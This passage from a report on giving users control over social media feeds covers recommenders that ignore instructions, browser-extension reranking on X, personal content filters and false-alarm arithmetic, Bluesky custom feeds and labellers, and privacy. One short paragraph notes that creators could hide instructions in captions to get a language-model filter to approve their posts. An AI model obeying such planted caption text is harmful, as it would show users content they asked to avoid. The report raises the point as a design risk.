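Conflicts of this kind are probably common, and not only among people who watch videos because they are horrified by them. Users of Meta's CLEAR system spent less time on videos about subjects they had requested than on other videos. A recommender that gives watch time priority over instructions would therefore tend to show people less of what they ask for, even when they haven't changed their minds.

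However, a rule that ignores all later behaviour can become outdated. Someone who asked for no baby videos during a difficult year may welcome them later and have forgotten the setting. Trattner suggests that "show less" can keep adapting to behaviour, but a pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related article shouldn't end it early. Trattner also wants platforms to let people suspend a single inferred interest without losing the rest of their profile, and to explain what they will see instead.

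In its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, the European Commission recommends that user feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects, and that platforms let users reset their feeds completely and permanently. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when assessing whether platforms meet their duties to minors under the Digital Services Act. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could cover unfair personalisation for users of all ages.

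Auditors could test these promises much as they tested the "not interested" buttons. They would give matched accounts the same instruction, have some of them later watch videos on the rejected subject, and record whether the platform recommends it again before the stated end date. The test would also need accounts that ignore the subject afterwards, which the TikTok audit lacked, because an instruction can become less effective even without new viewing.

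### Reranking in the browser

A user who doesn't trust the platform to obey can install software that acts on the feed after it arrives. The best-known research example is the browser extension in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. It worked on X's website, roughly as follows:

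1. The user opens the feed, and X sends a batch of posts to the browser.
2. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and sends the posts to the researchers' server.
3. A language model scores each post for eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude or partisan animosity, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties.
4. The software changes the positions of the posts that express these attitudes.
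5. The browser displays the new order.

To suppress spiders instead, a developer would only need to change the question in the third step. X would not have to retrain or disclose anything.

The page has to wait for the scores. If a model takes half a second per post and scores 35 posts one after another, the user waits more than 17 seconds. Scoring them all at once cuts the wait to about half a second plus the time to send the data. The extension can also show the first few posts as soon as their scores arrive, or reuse the score of a post it has already processed for another user.

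Cost depends mainly on whether the model reads text or watches video. Suppose a user sees 300 posts a day, each post takes 200 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), and a million tokens cost 10 cents. Reading the text of every post then costs 18 cents a month. A twenty-second clip sampled at one frame per second, with 250 tokens per frame, takes 5,000 tokens, so watching 300 clips a day costs $4.50 a month. These prices are illustrative, but video costs 25 times as much as text in this example, which is why a cheap extension would read only the caption and miss Rosie the tarantula.

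The extension can only work with the posts that X delivers. If five of 35 posts show spiders, it can hide them, which leaves 30, or move them to the bottom, where a user who keeps scrolling will reach them. It can load the next batch, but the same recommender chooses those posts too. Such extensions also don't work in the platforms' phone apps.

Hiding posts also affects what the platform learns. The user no longer watches spider clips in horror, which removes one reason for X to recommend them. But X also receives no "not interested" feedback, so it has no explicit evidence that the user objects. An extension could press the platform's feedback button whenever it hides a post, as Mozilla's did when volunteers rejected a video. However, if the classifier hid a post by mistake, the platform would then learn a dislike that the user doesn't have.

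### What the field experiment on X found

Piccardi and colleagues tested their extension with 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The extension reduced exposure to posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity in one experiment and increased it in another. Each experiment had a comparison group whose feeds kept their usual level of such posts.

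The main outcome was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the opposing party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Less exposure made the ratings more than two points warmer, and more exposure made them more than two points colder. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. A two-point shift is comparable to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party.

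The experiment mainly shows that the method is practical for suppressing unwanted posts. Outsiders reordered a major platform's feed for over a thousand people, in real use and without the company's cooperation, and the change was large enough to affect how people felt. The experiment doesn't show that users got a feed closer to their own wishes. The researchers targeted posts that were harmful by an outside standard, not posts that each user didn't want, and some participants may have enjoyed the hostile posts. Volunteers who install a research extension and use X in a desktop browser may also differ from people who scroll on a phone.

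The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley announced in 2024, extends the approach to several rerankers at once. Teams submitted ranking algorithms for testing through a browser extension on Facebook, X and Reddit. The competition too has social aims, such as reducing conflict and improving well-being, rather than the aim of showing people fewer of the posts they reject.

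### Filters that users describe themselves

Users have to define what counts as unwanted content. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Leijie Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of doing this. In the study, 37 non-programmers built personal moderation filters by labelling examples, writing rules, and writing a prompt for a language model. Prompts performed best overall, but participants preferred different methods in different situations and had trouble improving their filters with every method.

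Refining the instruction is hard partly because the user sees the spiders that the filter misses but not the heron videos that it wrongly hides. The user will therefore tend to keep broadening the instruction. A list of recently hidden posts would help, though it would have to show only captions to spare this user the pictures of spiders.

Wrongly hidden posts can outnumber the right ones even when a filter seems accurate. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 posts show spiders, and the filter catches 95% of them but also hides 2% of everything else:

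| | Posts | Hidden by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| With spiders | 10 | 9.5 |
| Without spiders | 990 | 19.8 |

About two thirds of the hidden posts contain no spiders. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% reduces the wrongly hidden posts to two, about one in six of those hidden. The false-alarm rate has to be lower when the unwanted subject is rarer. Accuracy alone would be misleading, since the first filter is right about 98% of the time and a filter that hides nothing is right 99%.

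When the software is unsure whether a post is unwanted, it could blur the post instead of removing it and add a note such as "may contain a spider". If the software is wrong, the user can reveal the post with one tap. This works for images and videos but less well for text, where the warning itself may mention what the user wanted to avoid. Moving doubtful posts down the feed is milder but gives weaker protection.

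Creators could also try to fool the filter. If a language model reads captions, a creator may write one that instructs the model to approve the post. Few people have a motive to get posts about tarantulas past a stranger's filter, but advertisers and political campaigners would have one for their own posts.

### Custom feeds and labels on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, lets outside developers change what users see without altering the page after it arrives. One way is through a custom feed, a program that anyone can write and run on their own server. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky sends a request to that server, which selects and orders the posts and returns their identifiers. Bluesky then fetches and displays the posts.

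A custom feed can draw on any public post on the network. If it drops five spider posts, it can replace them with five others, which a browser extension can't do. But its operator has to retrieve and rank the posts, and may know little about what each user likes. Threads also has custom feeds, but users only pick topics or people, and Meta runs the software.

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2025) lets people build such a feed by describing what they want in ordinary language. In a study lasting several weeks, 15 Bluesky users were able to find new content and filter out irrelevant or toxic posts, but found that this took more effort than they were used to. People who volunteer for such a study are likely to be more patient than most, so the effort may be a serious obstacle to wider use.

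Labelling services require less from the user. A labeller, which may be a company, a volunteer group or a program, attaches tags to posts or accounts. Subscribers choose whether Bluesky should hide posts with a given tag, cover them with a warning, or show them as usual. The company's announcement, *Bluesky's Stackable Approach to Moderation* (2024), uses the same example as this report. It describes a hypothetical service called "Spider Shield" that tags pictures of spiders, which Bluesky then hides from subscribers.

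For a subscriber who chooses "hide", a label acts as a hard filter. It applies throughout the app, while a custom feed protects users only while they are reading that feed. But if the labeller takes ten minutes to find and tag a picture, anyone who scrolls past it before then will see it.

Labelling can also spread the cost among subscribers. If a network carries three million posts a day and, as before, checking the text of each takes 200 tokens at 10 cents per million, a labeller that checks every post spends $60 a day. With 10,000 subscribers, that is 0.6 cents per person per day, the same as the text-only browser extension. With a million subscribers, it is 0.006 cents. Checking pictures would cost more, but subscribers would share that cost too.

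Subscribers also have to accept the labeller's definition. One service might tag cartoon spiders and another only photographs, and neither will suit every user. A written instruction can be more precise ("drawings are fine"), but the software must then judge each post separately for each person instead of labelling it once for all subscribers.

### Privacy and permission

An extension that reranks a feed has to read it, including posts that friends shared only with a small circle. Those friends never agreed to send their posts to a research server or an AI company. The user's instructions can also be revealing, since a list of things they can't bear to see may point to an illness or a bereavement. Developers can reduce the risk by running a small model on the user's device so that no data leaves it, though filtering is then slower or less accurate. On Bluesky the problem is smaller, because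 posts are already public and a labeller can work without identifying who reads its labels. The operator of a custom feed can still learn which users open it.

The other obstacle is the platform, since a page redesign can break an extension overnight and companies can use their terms of service against developers. In 2021, Facebook permanently banned Louis Barclay, who made an extension called Unfollow Everything that emptied a user's feed by unfollowing every friend, group and page. Ethan Zuckerman, an internet scholar who wanted to release a similar tool, sued Meta in 2024 for a ruling that doing so would be lawful. He relied on a provision of American law that protects makers of tools for blocking objectionable content. A federal judge dismissed the case that November without deciding the question, because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool.

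Platforms have good reason to be cautious, because an extension that can read and rewrite a feed can also steal data or insert advertisements. But a company can check for those abuses without forbidding every outside filter. It could, for example, offer an official interface that sends the text of each post to an approved program and lets the program reorder the posts. Bluesky's labels and custom feeds already work through official interfaces like this, though Bluesky's business, unlike Meta's, doesn't depend on advertisements placed between posts.
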